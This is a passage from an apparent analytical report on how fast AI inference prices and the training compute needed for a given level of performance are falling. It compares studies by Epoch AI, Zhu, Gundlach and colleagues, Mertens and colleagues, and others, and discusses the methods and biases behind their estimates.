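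Estimates of A usually also assume that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. The Epoch AI post admits that this assumption, which its author made in an earlier paper, is clearly false. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) explains how it can bias estimates when the quality of a laboratory's methods affects how much compute it uses. If laboratories with better methods also use more compute, a regression attributes the effect of the methods to compute, so it overestimates k and underestimates efficiency growth. If they use less compute, the errors are reversed. Using families avoids this bias in k, but it can still affect comparisons of b between companies. For instance, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Treating that gap as one month of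 progress would imply that efficiency grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, per year.

Finally, the same A must apply to new capabilities as well as old ones. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates catch-up progress at about 60-fold a year. With compute growing fivefold, using that rate in the earlier sum would cut the wait for a thousandfold increase to 1.2 years. But progress at the frontier may be much slower, because there is no stronger model to learn from. If none of the catch-up gain carried over to the frontier, old abilities would still get cheaper every year, but the new one would take the full 4.3 years needed for compute to grow a thousandfold.

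## The falling price of a given level of performance

Altman's tenfold rule is about prices, which are the easiest kind of cost to observe because AI companies publish them. But the models on sale keep improving, so a rate of decline means little unless the analyst holds quality constant. Most analysts do this by tracking the price at fixed performance, which is the lowest price at which some available model reaches a set benchmark score. They typically work like this:

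1. Choose a benchmark and a score on it, such as the score of the original GPT-4.
2. Go through the models that reach this score in order of release, and keep each one that is cheaper than all the earlier ones. A price cut to an existing model counts as a new entry.
3. Plot the natural logarithm of the remaining prices against time and fit a straight line. If the line falls by r a year, the price falls by a factor of e^r a year.

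### Where the tenfold figure comes from

The rule goes back at least to November 2024, three months before Altman's essay. *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), a post for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, tracked the price of the cheapest model that scored at least 42 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When GPT-3 became publicly available in November 2021, it was the only model that could do this, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, did it for $0.06, a thousandfold fall, or tenfold a year. For a score of 83, which no model reached before GPT-4, the price had fallen 62-fold since March 2023, or about 12-fold a year.

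The best model had not become cheaper. Appenzeller notes that o1, OpenAI's leading model at the time, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at its launch.

Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI applied the method more widely in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025). They used six benchmarks, and whenever a new model beat all earlier ones on a benchmark, they took its score as a level to track. For GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, the cheapest models were these:

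| Date | Cheapest model so far | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The line through these six points falls 40-fold a year. Comparing only the first and last prices gives about 27-fold a year, so the estimate depends on the method.

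Cottier and colleagues found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year across all benchmarks and performance levels, with a median of 50-fold. The 900-fold rate is for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond. That price fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months, between May and December 2024, a 62-fold fall that would have reached roughly 900-fold if it had continued for a full year. The trend line is based on four models, the fewest that Cottier and colleagues would accept. The 9-fold rate, for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on a coding test, has a firmer basis, with six models over 18 months.

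The study left out reasoning models, which write much longer answers and so can be expensive per question even when they are cheap per token. That made sense for a study of token prices, but reasoning models would soon have the top scores on most benchmarks.

### Epoch AI's price of thought

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a later report for Epoch AI, measures the cost of reaching a given benchmark score instead of the cost of a token. The data cover five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each score and date, the report uses the lowest cost across the available models, reasoning settings and token limits. A model that needs fewer tokens therefore counts as cheaper even if each token costs the same.

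Roodman and Bye's main result is that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, about 8% of the cost remains after a year (0.53⁴), which is the 13-fold yearly fall they give in their summary. They add that coarser evidence points to a similar rate since November 2021.

Roodman and Bye's GPQA Diamond example shows a larger fall in cost. They identify the OpenAI model that needed 30 cents a question to score 75% in January 2025 as o3, but the release date they give is that of its smaller version, o3-mini. They found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well just under 18 months later for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall, or about 80-fold a year.

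Roodman and Bye also find that the cost of a given level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, so an example six times faster than the average is not necessarily cherry-picked. The cost falls by 66% a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year, and by 32% a quarter two years later, or 4.7-fold a year. If the rate slows evenly in between, a job that costs $100 when a model can first do it costs about $2.70 after one year and 28 cents after two. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

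This helps to explain the wide range in the earlier study. GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond was new when the 900-fold trend began. For GPT-3's level on MMLU, the prices that Cottier and colleagues collected fell about 14-fold a year from late 2021 to March 2023, but only about 3.5-fold a year from December 2023 to October 2024. Age can't be the whole explanation, though, because they also found that prices fell faster after January 2024 even for levels that models had reached before then.

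The rate also varies by subject. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics but 7- to 10-fold on game puzzles. Altman's tenfold is therefore reasonable as a rough average over subjects and ages, but a poor guide to any particular case.

### A price index for the whole market

Economists' older method of measuring prices when products change gives a far slower fall. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for AI models available through an API (a connection for other software), along with 4,605 benchmark scores. A statistical model much like that of Ho and colleagues combines the scores into one capability number for each AI model.

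The simplest index, called a matched-model index, tracks each model's own price from month to month. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics prices software this way. From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index for AI fell by only 0.07 a year in natural logs, or about 7%. Developers rarely cut the price of an existing model. Instead, they release a better one at a similar price, which the index doesn't include as a price fall.

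Zhu's main index corrects for this with what economists call a hedonic regression:

ln(price) = constant + β × capability + month effect

Here β measures how much price rises with capability, and the month effects track how the price of a given level of capability changes over time. By this measure, prices fell by 0.51 a year in logs, or about 40%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Using different benchmarks or handling the error in the capability scores differently gives annual declines between 0.34 and 0.89 in logs.

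The whole fall comes from better models. The average posted price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year in logs, while their average capability rose by almost 1.5 standard deviations over the 18 months. At the market price of capability, that improvement was worth 0.58 a year. Subtracting the 0.07 rise in posted prices gives the fall of 0.51 a year.

The fall was also lumpy. February and September 2025 account for half of it, mostly because of a few new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's cheap GPT-5 nano. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall at all. Its estimated change was a rise of 0.05 in logs, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28. (An earlier version of the paper gave a faster overall rate, 0.73, because it included August 2026, when the prices came from a different source.)

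CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post from August 2026, tracks the price of the cheapest model at a fixed level on another capability index. That price fell from $1.22 per task in February to $0.022 in August, a 56-fold drop in under six months. The company wanted to search about 10,000 scientific papers for cases where researchers had reused data. The job would have cost several thousand dollars at March prices, and by August it cost a little over $100.

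### Why the two measures differ so much

Much of the gap comes from averaging. Suppose nine equally capable models cost $10 per million tokens each, and a tenth launches at $1. The lowest price falls tenfold, but a regression on log prices uses the geometric mean, which falls only from $10 to $7.94. Zhu gives every listing the same weight, including old models that few customers may still choose, so one very cheap new model among nearly 300 listings hardly moves the index.

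Averaging can't explain everything, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest models and still found a slow fall. All the rates in this table are from Zhu except the last, which is from Roodman and Bye:

| Measure | Fall per year in logs | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's own price | 0.07 | 1.07 |
| Cheapest model above the median capability of January 2025 | 0.46 | 1.6 |
| Main index, all models, constant capability | 0.51 | 1.7 |
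| Cheapest model above the 75th percentile of January 2025 | 0.84 | 2.3 |
| 56 models in 2025, constant capability, equal weights | 1.94 | 7 |
| The same 56 models, weighted by use | 3.07 | 22 |
| Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score | 2.56 | 13 |

Part of the remaining gap arises because Zhu's main results are prices per token, which don't count any saving from using fewer tokens, as in the FrontierMath case from the opening section. The performance levels also differ. Several models had already passed Zhu's two thresholds by January 2025, and prices fall more slowly for established levels than for new ones.

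The two rows for 56 models are a reason not to read too much into the headline figure of 0.51. They cover models whose use Zhu could trace through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers. Even with equal weights, prices in this group fell sevenfold in a year, and weighting by use made the fall three times larger. The group is small and the estimator differs, so the result can't replace the main index, but it suggests that the models people actually use got cheaper much faster than the average listing.

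Both approaches are valid for different purposes. A statistician who wants to know how much of a rise in AI spending is real growth needs an index of the whole market, preferably weighted by spending. The cheapest-model measure seems better for judging how fast the technology improves, because an outdated list price for an old model is no evidence of what is now possible.

A reader of Roodman and Bye's post argued for using something like the price per completed task, because real work needs retries, checks and a person to approve the result, and the cost of all that probably falls much more slowly than the cost of a benchmark score. Zhu computed prices per completed task by multiplying each model's price by the number of tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. Depending on the method, the estimated yearly change in the log price ranges from −0.58 to +0.79, and every interval includes zero.

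Zhu says outright that these data cannot test Epoch AI's 13-fold figure, so they aren't evidence against it. The token counts date from July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to all earlier months, so the series can't show changes in how many tokens a model uses. It also includes only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest way to reach some level of performance in Epoch AI's data. Neither study includes the human checking that the reader had in mind.

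### How much of the fall is algorithmic

The equation in the previous section depends on the growth of A, the efficiency of algorithms, but prices also fall for other reasons. Appenzeller lists several, including cheaper chips and lower profit margins due to competition among companies that host open models. Other causes on the list, such as smaller models trained on more text and arithmetic with shorter numbers, reduce the computation needed for each answer.

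Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *The Price of Progress*. Using prices from April 2024 to November 2025, they calculated the cost of running each model on GPQA Diamond, on a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering tasks. They then regressed the log of the cost on the date and the log-odds of a correct answer, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

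The cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on AIME. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified is 4.7-fold, but its 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the data are consistent with no fall. Gundlach and colleagues say their rates are lower than Cottier and colleagues' because they count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, leave out the early years of the market, and have far more models per benchmark.

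To remove the effect of competition, they repeated the regression with open-weight models only, meaning models that anyone can download and run. Since any company can sell access to such a model, its price should stay close to the cost of the chips it runs on. Open models got cheaper by 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. To remove the effect of better chips, they used an estimate that the cost of a fixed amount of chip performance falls 30% a year, which means dividing by 1/0.7, or 1.43. That leaves about threefold a year, which they attribute to algorithms. Dividing the all-model rate by the open-model rate gives the part due to competition:

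| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Total fall in price | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The last three factors in each column multiply to give the total. On a log scale, algorithms account for about 70% of the fall in price on GPQA Diamond but just under half on AIME.

The hardware step is fairly safe, since using Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49-fold a year would only change the result from 3.2 or 3.3 to 3.1. The choice of models is a bigger concern. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open models, not only those that improved on earlier ones in score or price, the algorithmic factor dropped to 1.9 on AIME and to 0.85 on GPQA Diamond, which would mean that the work needed for a given GPQA Diamond score had grown. They reply that developers build many models for speed or for other abilities, so these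 models aren't attempts to reach the score cheaply. That is a fair reason to exclude them, but a threefold rate that depends on excluding them is not very solid. Even the preferred estimates have 90% intervals of about 1.5 to 7 and 1.4 to 8.

"Algorithms" is also a broad label for whatever remains after the two divisions. It includes better data and distillation, and would include more efficient serving software. If companies that host open models accepted thinner margins over these months, some of the threefold gain came from competition. The threefold rate is also for inference, and training efficiency may grow at a different pace.

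A separate estimate gives the result some support. Threefold a year from algorithms and about 1.5-fold from hardware multiply to 4.5-fold, and Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a two-year-old level of performance falls 4.7-fold a year. If they are right that a new level carries a premium which competition later removes, the price of an old level should fall at about the rate that technology alone would lower it. The match could be a coincidence, since the benchmarks and periods differ. Gundlach and colleagues also find that prices fall faster for higher levels of performance. On GPQA Diamond, the price of the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year and that of the lowest only 1.7-fold.

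### Are companies subsidising the fall?

Nils Lehr, another reader of Roodman and Bye's post, objected that investors have allowed AI companies to run large losses, so part of the fall in price may be a subsidy to users. The objection is weaker than it looks, because if a company always sells at half its cost, its prices fall as fast as its costs. Prices fall faster than costs only if the subsidy grows relative to cost or the profit margin shrinks.

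The price of a given level of performance can fall faster than its cost for only so long. If costs fell 4.6-fold a year, like the price of open models, and prices fell 13-fold, the ratio of price to cost would shrink about 22-fold in three years. A company that started out charging ten times its cost would then be charging less than half its cost. But each new level of performance starts with a new premium, so competition can keep adding to the measured rate of price decline year after year without driving the whole industry's prices below cost.

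A single pricing decision can greatly change the measured fall. If the $0.0004 for GPT-5.6 Luna in Roodman and Bye's example reflects OpenAI's 80% price cut of July 2026, the fall without that cut would have been 145-fold instead of 725-fold, or about 28-fold a year instead of 80-fold. Fortune (2026) reported that competition had forced AI laboratories to make such cuts, and that Anthropic had announced its own in August. It also reported that customers were switching to cheaper, simpler models, which lowers the average price people pay but does not directly affect the price of a given level of performance.

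Published prices can also understate the fall. Large customers negotiate discounts that outsiders don't see, and Zhu points out that if those discounts have grown, actual prices have fallen faster than listed ones.

### Contaminated benchmarks

All these studies depend on benchmark scores, and a model can score well because its training data contained the questions, a problem known as contamination. Measures that track the cheapest model are especially vulnerable, because one contaminated cheap model is enough to lower the recorded price. Appenzeller concedes that developers can easily train on MMLU, by accident or on purpose. Cottier and colleagues think that training with benchmarks in mind has become more common since 2024, when the fastest price falls in their data also begin.

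OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that the company stopped using the benchmark, which it had published in 2024, because of faulty tests and because the tasks had leaked into training data. SWE-bench Verified is one of the three benchmarks in *The Price of Progress*, though the estimate for it was already too uncertain to support strong conclusions. Leaks could also have contributed to the faster fall in costs on mathematics than on game puzzles, but developers have used reinforcement learning to improve their models at mathematics, and that real improvement would produce the same pattern.

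Zhu measured how much a price index can depend on suspect benchmarks. Ten benchmarks connect the older and newer models on the capability scale. Zhu could test nine of them for whether models from different years scored differently than their overall capability would predict, and on six they did. Contamination could cause this pattern, but so could other differences between models from different years.

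Zhu then rebuilt the scale without those six. The ranking of the models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old order and the new, but the estimated yearly fall in price shrank. In logs, it went from 0.89 to 0.38 a year in the version that takes the capability scores at face value, and from 0.51 to 0.34 in the main version, where the change is within the margin of error.

This happens because the index uses the distances between models as well as their order. Without the six benchmarks, one standard deviation of capability corresponds to only about half as large a difference in price, so the same improvement in the models on sale adds only about half as much to the measured fall in price. Because capability has no natural unit, as noted earlier, two scales can rank models almost identically and still give rates of price decline that differ by a factor of two.

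### Rising prices at the frontier

Although any given score gets cheaper to reach, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-holding model on their benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. In their example, if inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

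Another of their regressions contains both claims about AI progress at once. For the models on GPQA Diamond that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, it comes to

ln(odds of a correct answer) = constant + 0.57 × log₁₀(cost) + 0.68 × years

At any given date, spending ten times as much on inference multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^0.57, or about 1.8, which is the logarithmic claim. (The logarithm of cost has to be base 10 for this to agree with the paper's other results.) At constant spending, the odds roughly double each year (e^0.68). When Gundlach and colleagues left cost out of the regression, the yearly gain in log-odds rose from 0.68 to 1.30, so about half of the progress on this benchmark accompanied higher spending. Spending mattered much less on the other two benchmarks.

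Holding the odds constant in the formula gives another estimate of the fall in price, a factor of 10^(0.68/0.57), or about 16 a year. This is three times the 5.3-fold annual fall estimated earlier from the same models. The difference is purely statistical, because when points scatter around a line, predicting cost from score gives a different slope from predicting score from cost. The true relationship often lies between the two. A similar calculation for AIME gives a fall of about 29-fold a year instead of 11.7-fold. The threefold rate for algorithms comes from the regression with the slower falls, so it may well be too low.

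## The training compute needed for a given level of performance

Training compute measures algorithmic progress more directly than price does, because chip costs and profit margins don't affect a count of operations. The yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given level of performance is the growth rate of A in the equation for effective compute.

Nobody can observe A directly. Cunningham and colleagues compare it to productivity, which economists measure as the growth in output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. Algorithmic progress is likewise the gain in capability that growth in training compute does not explain, so any error in the compute or capability figures ends up in the estimate. To estimate it from existing models, researchers either track the least compute that reaches a chosen level of capability, or fit a statistical model of capability, compute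 and date to many AI models at once.

### Tracking the least compute

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) counted the operations needed to train later image-recognition networks from scratch until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

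That count is the number of passes through the training images multiplied by the operations in each pass. These are the networks that needed less compute than any before them:

| Network | Year | Saving in passes | Saving in operations per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
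| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

To match AlexNet's accuracy, GoogLeNet needed one-eleventh as many passes over the training data but 2.6 times as many operations in each, which cut total compute about fourfold. By 2019, seven years after AlexNet, the saving was 44-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. Hernandez and Brown put the doubling time of efficiency at 16 months. Moore's law gave an 11-fold saving over the same period.

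Even in this well-controlled case, the result depends on small choices. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if training had stopped there, the 44-fold reduction in compute would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that sets how fast a network adjusts during training. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four without meaningfully changing the networks' final accuracy.

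Outsiders can't retrain the largest language models, so they have to combine published scores with estimates of training compute. Aaron Scher did this for models from 2023 to 2025 in his December 2025 post for MIRI, the source of the 60-fold rate of catch-up progress mentioned earlier. Scher used capability scores from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis and, for each of several score levels, fitted a line through the record-low compute figures.

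The median line falls 16-fold a year. The 60-fold figure is an average of the lines on a log scale, weighted by Scher's judgement of how much each level should count. Much of the gap comes from a single level at which the compute needed fell about 30,000-fold a year, an outlier that raises the average but barely affects the median. Scher's overall estimate for the following year, which also takes earlier research into account, is a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

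The result also depends on whose models are in the sample. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Among ten major developers, the least training compute used to reach a score of 15%, after a correction for guessing, fell 50-fold. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. These falls work out at about 6-fold and 60-fold a year over the 26 months from January 2023, when a model had already passed 15%, to March 2025.

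Some of that difference is a statistical effect. Scores and compute estimates both contain errors, so a larger number of models makes it more likely that one appears to have reached the level with very little compute. The record low can keep falling just because developers release more models.

### Fitting a statistical model

A statistical model uses every AI model in the data, not just the record-setters, so one outlier matters less. The best-known example is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues for prediction error, and let parameters and data each become more effective over time:

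loss = a/(N × e^(pt))^α + b/(D × e^(qt))^β

As before, N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The yearly rates p and q measure how fast developers get more out of each parameter and each token. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so compute efficiency grows at the rate p + q, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 ÷ (p + q) years.

Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to the losses of 231 models from 2012 to 2023, measured on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They tried about 90 versions and judged each by how well it predicted the losses of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed halves every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a 2.7-fold fall per year (1.8-fold to 6.3-fold), which people usually round to threefold.

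The study's most quoted number, a 22,000-fold gain, comes from extrapolating the trend over 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues point out that they never observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their data, and that they have no compelling evidence that modern methods could make an extremely small model as good as a much larger one. Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, reports in the newsletter post for Epoch AI that updated data leave the central estimate at threefold but widen the interval, which now runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

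Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) had already used this approach on ImageNet and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every nine months, which means it falls 2.5-fold a year.

Mertens and colleagues added a separate term for each developer:

ln(odds of a correct answer) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect

The period effect measures progress that all developers share. Between the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) and the last (July 2024 to March 2025), this progress improved performance by the same amount as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19.5 months apart, so the shared gain is roughly 3.5-fold a year. This is far below the 60-fold a year found in the same data by tracking the least compute any developer used to reach a given level of performance.

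### The estimates side by side

People inside AI companies know how much compute their own models used. Amodei based his guess of fourfold a year on a 2020 paper by his team that put algorithmic progress at 1.68-fold a year, equivalent to a 16-month doubling time. He thought the pace had probably increased a great deal since then. He said leading companies regularly find improvements worth about 1.2-fold, sometimes find one worth 2-fold, and occasionally find one worth 10-fold. If the gains multiply, two of the 2-fold improvements or about eight of the 1.2-fold ones would make up his fourfold. He gave no data for the estimate.

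In the newsletter post, Anson Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls tenfold a year, counting all of training, including post-training. He admits that his number might change from one day to the next. The main reason to believe the rate is at least several-fold is that different methods all give estimates that high. As a simple check, the post compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025 that used about as much training compute but does much better on MMLU. The scores of other GPT models show roughly how much compute the older methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b's score, and this implies progress of 2- to 5-fold a year.

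The newest estimate, from October 2026, averages four earlier results and includes no new measurement of training compute. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) arrives at a rate of 0.92 a year in natural logs, or 2.5-fold a year. Half the weight goes to the threefold yearly fall in inference costs that Gundlach and colleagues attributed to algorithms, because Tadepalli is mainly interested in the cost of running AI researchers. The other half is split equally between the 2024 language study, the ImageNet study and the scale-independent part of the gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which is only 0.09 a year. Without that last component, the average would be about 2.9-fold a year.

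| Source | What it covers | Method | Period | Fall in compute per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition at AlexNet's level | Least compute | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 1.6-fold if AlexNet had stopped early |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | Statistical model | From 2012 | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction | Statistical model | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%), later 1.5 to 64 |
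| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro | Statistical model with developer effects | 2022–2025 | 3.5-fold | No interval for the yearly rate |
| Mertens and colleagues | A score of 15% on MMLU-Pro | Least compute | 2023–2025 | 6-fold or 60-fold | Depends on the sample |
| Amodei | Training cost | Guess | January 2025 | 4-fold | None given |
| Scher, for MIRI | Benchmark index | Least compute | 2023–2025 | 16-fold or 60-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) around a best guess of 20 |
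| Anson Ho, for Epoch AI | All training | Judgement | 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |
| Tadepalli | Mixture of training and inference | Weighted average | 2012–2025 | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 (95%) |

Using stitched benchmarks, Ho and colleagues arrived at a main estimate of sixfold, which is in the middle of this range. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker studied time horizons and estimated a rate of about threefold.

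Policy documents quote very different parts of the range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a 2- to 6-fold fall a year, citing a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026), an August paper about whether governments can restrain advanced AI, gives 3- to 60-fold. It warns that rules based on a threshold of training compute stop working if dangerous models can be trained with less compute than the threshold. The compute needed for a given model falls a thousandfold in 6.3 years at threefold a year, and in 1.7 years at 60-fold.

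### Why the estimates disagree

Some of these numbers are compatible because they measure different things. The 2024 language study covers only pre-training and measures how well models predict text. Scher measures benchmark scores, which also reflect post-training, and includes models that learned from stronger ones. Threefold for pre-training and 20-fold for catch-up progress on benchmarks could both be right.

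Much of the remaining disagreement comes from scarce data. Estimating the trend requires each model's training compute, capability and release date, but companies often don't disclose the compute. Old and new models have also seldom been evaluated on the same tests. The trend line for one capability level may therefore depend on a handful of models.

With so few models, an inefficient one can badly distort the rate. If the first model to reach a level used f times as much compute as the methods of its day required, and a normally efficient model reaches it t years later, the measured yearly rate is too high by a factor of f^(1/t). When f is 5, that factor is 1.3 over seven years, 5 over one year and 240 million over one month, which is the absurd figure from the earlier comparison of GPT-5 with Grok 4. A fivefold difference in efficiency between two companies is not unusual, so rates measured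 over many years are more reliable.

Estimates can also be wrong because they leave out post-training compute. Companies publish little about how much compute they use for post-training, so most figures cover mainly pre-training, while benchmark scores reflect both stages. Suppose a company uses 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and the same again for reinforcement learning, and the result matches an older model that took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The true reduction in compute is twofold, but an analyst who sees only the pre-training figure will record a fourfold reduction.

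A study of text prediction has the opposite problem, since it misses the gains from post-training. One estimate in Epoch AI's list is that reasoning training improved early reasoning models' results on tests such as GPQA by about as much as using ten times the compute would have.

Finally, developers can tune their models to particular benchmarks. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on a set of hard mathematics problems, the shared gain rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold. The gap in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentile of models, after allowing for developer and date, rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suspect that some developers had targeted mathematics. If so, efficiency on the benchmark grew faster than efficiency on tasks in general. Anson Ho thinks such tuning should make us only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models carry over some of what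 they learn to other tasks.

### Whitfill's objection

Parker Whitfill's objection, introduced earlier, is to the 2024 language study, which does not account for differences in efficiency between laboratories at any given date. Those differences can be large. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute as a typical small developer, and that Microsoft gets about 60 times as much.

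The estimate is too low if better-funded laboratories also have better methods, and too high if they have worse ones. The second case is possible because a laboratory with better methods can release the best model with less data than its rivals use, and may see no reason to use more.

Whitfill's note includes a proof of this for the amount of training data, and the algebra is the same for compute. Let g be the true yearly growth of efficiency and m that of compute, both in natural logs. Let s be the strength of the link, so that among models of the same date, 1% more compute goes with methods that are s% better. Whitfill's result then simplifies to

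estimated g + m = (true g + m) ÷ (1 + s)

Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold, so that effective compute grows 50-fold. If s is 0.2, a laboratory with ten times the compute has methods about 1.6 times as good. The regression estimate of growth in effective compute is then 50^(1/1.2), or 26-fold, and dividing by five leaves 5.2-fold for efficiency. If s is −0.2, the same steps give 27-fold, so a fairly weak link between compute and methods can make the estimate about half the true rate or nearly three times it.

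Whitfill also ran simulations with the release dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 language study. When the true gain in data efficiency was 45% a year, the regression estimated 16.5% if better methods tended to accompany larger datasets (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% if they tended to accompany smaller ones (a correlation of −0.5). Whitfill warns against taking the exact sizes of these errors seriously, because they depend on how much laboratories are assumed to differ.

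The 2024 study may have overstated the rate of progress ninefold, according to the note. The estimated rate has the data exponent β in its denominator, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. The study's fit to existing models gives a β of about 0.04, but experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the methods fixed give about 0.37. With the higher value, the time for the required compute to halve would rise from 8.4 months to more than six years, and efficiency would grow by only about 12% a year. Anson Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

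The ninefold figure is probably far too large, though. The experimental exponent comes from a formula with a floor, the part of the loss that no model can remove. The 2024 study's preferred formula has no floor, which makes the exponent smaller, as it did for Kaplan and colleagues. But leaving out the floor also weakens the measured effect of time in the same proportion, so the ratio of the two hardly changes. Ho and colleagues found that including a floor made no practical difference to their halving time. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass and says the exponents could differ for many other reasons.

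The regression by Mertens and colleagues removes part of the bias, because each company's developer effect captures any lasting advantage it has. Its rate of 3.5-fold a year is close to the older estimate of 2.7-fold, which suggests that differences between companies did not distort that estimate much. Mertens and colleagues also found that developers of larger models tend to be somewhat less efficient, but the relationship is not statistically significant. If it is real, s is negative and the uncorrected estimates are too high.

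Some bias could remain, because models from the same company also differ widely in efficiency. If companies save their largest training runs for their best methods, a developer effect does not correct the resulting bias. To address this, Whitfill prefers experiments in which the researcher decides how much compute each method gets.

### Has progress sped up since 2023?

The estimates generally rise over time, from 1.7-fold a year for 2012 to 2019 to between 3.5-fold and 60-fold a year since 2022, but the methods and tasks also changed. On ImageNet alone, tracking the least compute needed gives 1.7-fold a year and a statistical model gives 2.5-fold, so the change of method could explain all of the apparent speed-up from the 2020 vision study to the 2024 language study.

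In the 2024 study, Ho and colleagues also tested whether the rate of progress changed over time. They allowed it to differ before and after the start of a given year, for each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster in the later period every time, but the difference was large only for 2017. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though they note that they could not have detected a small one with their data.

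The fairest comparison for the years since 2023 is between the two regressions on language models, which give rates of 2.7-fold up to 2023 and 3.5-fold from early 2023 to late 2024. The difference is well within the margin of error, and the later figure includes some post-training, so there is little sign here that pre-training methods began to improve faster.

Capabilities did start improving faster in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates the April acceleration, described earlier, at 90%, and reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October. In the earlier calculation, the growth of effective compute rose from about 8-fold to about 60-fold a year. If training compute grew fivefold a year throughout, the growth of efficiency rose from 1.6-fold to 12-fold a year.

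That almost certainly overstates the change in training efficiency, because the calculation counts the benefit of reasoning models' extra inference compute as training efficiency. The acceleration most likely happened because post-training became a large new source of gains around 2024, while pre-training kept improving at about its old pace. Estimates based on benchmarks include the new gains and those based on text prediction don't, so the speed-up is partly real and partly due to the change in measurement. Anson Ho also thinks a speed-up is possible but is unsure how fast progress was before post-training became important.

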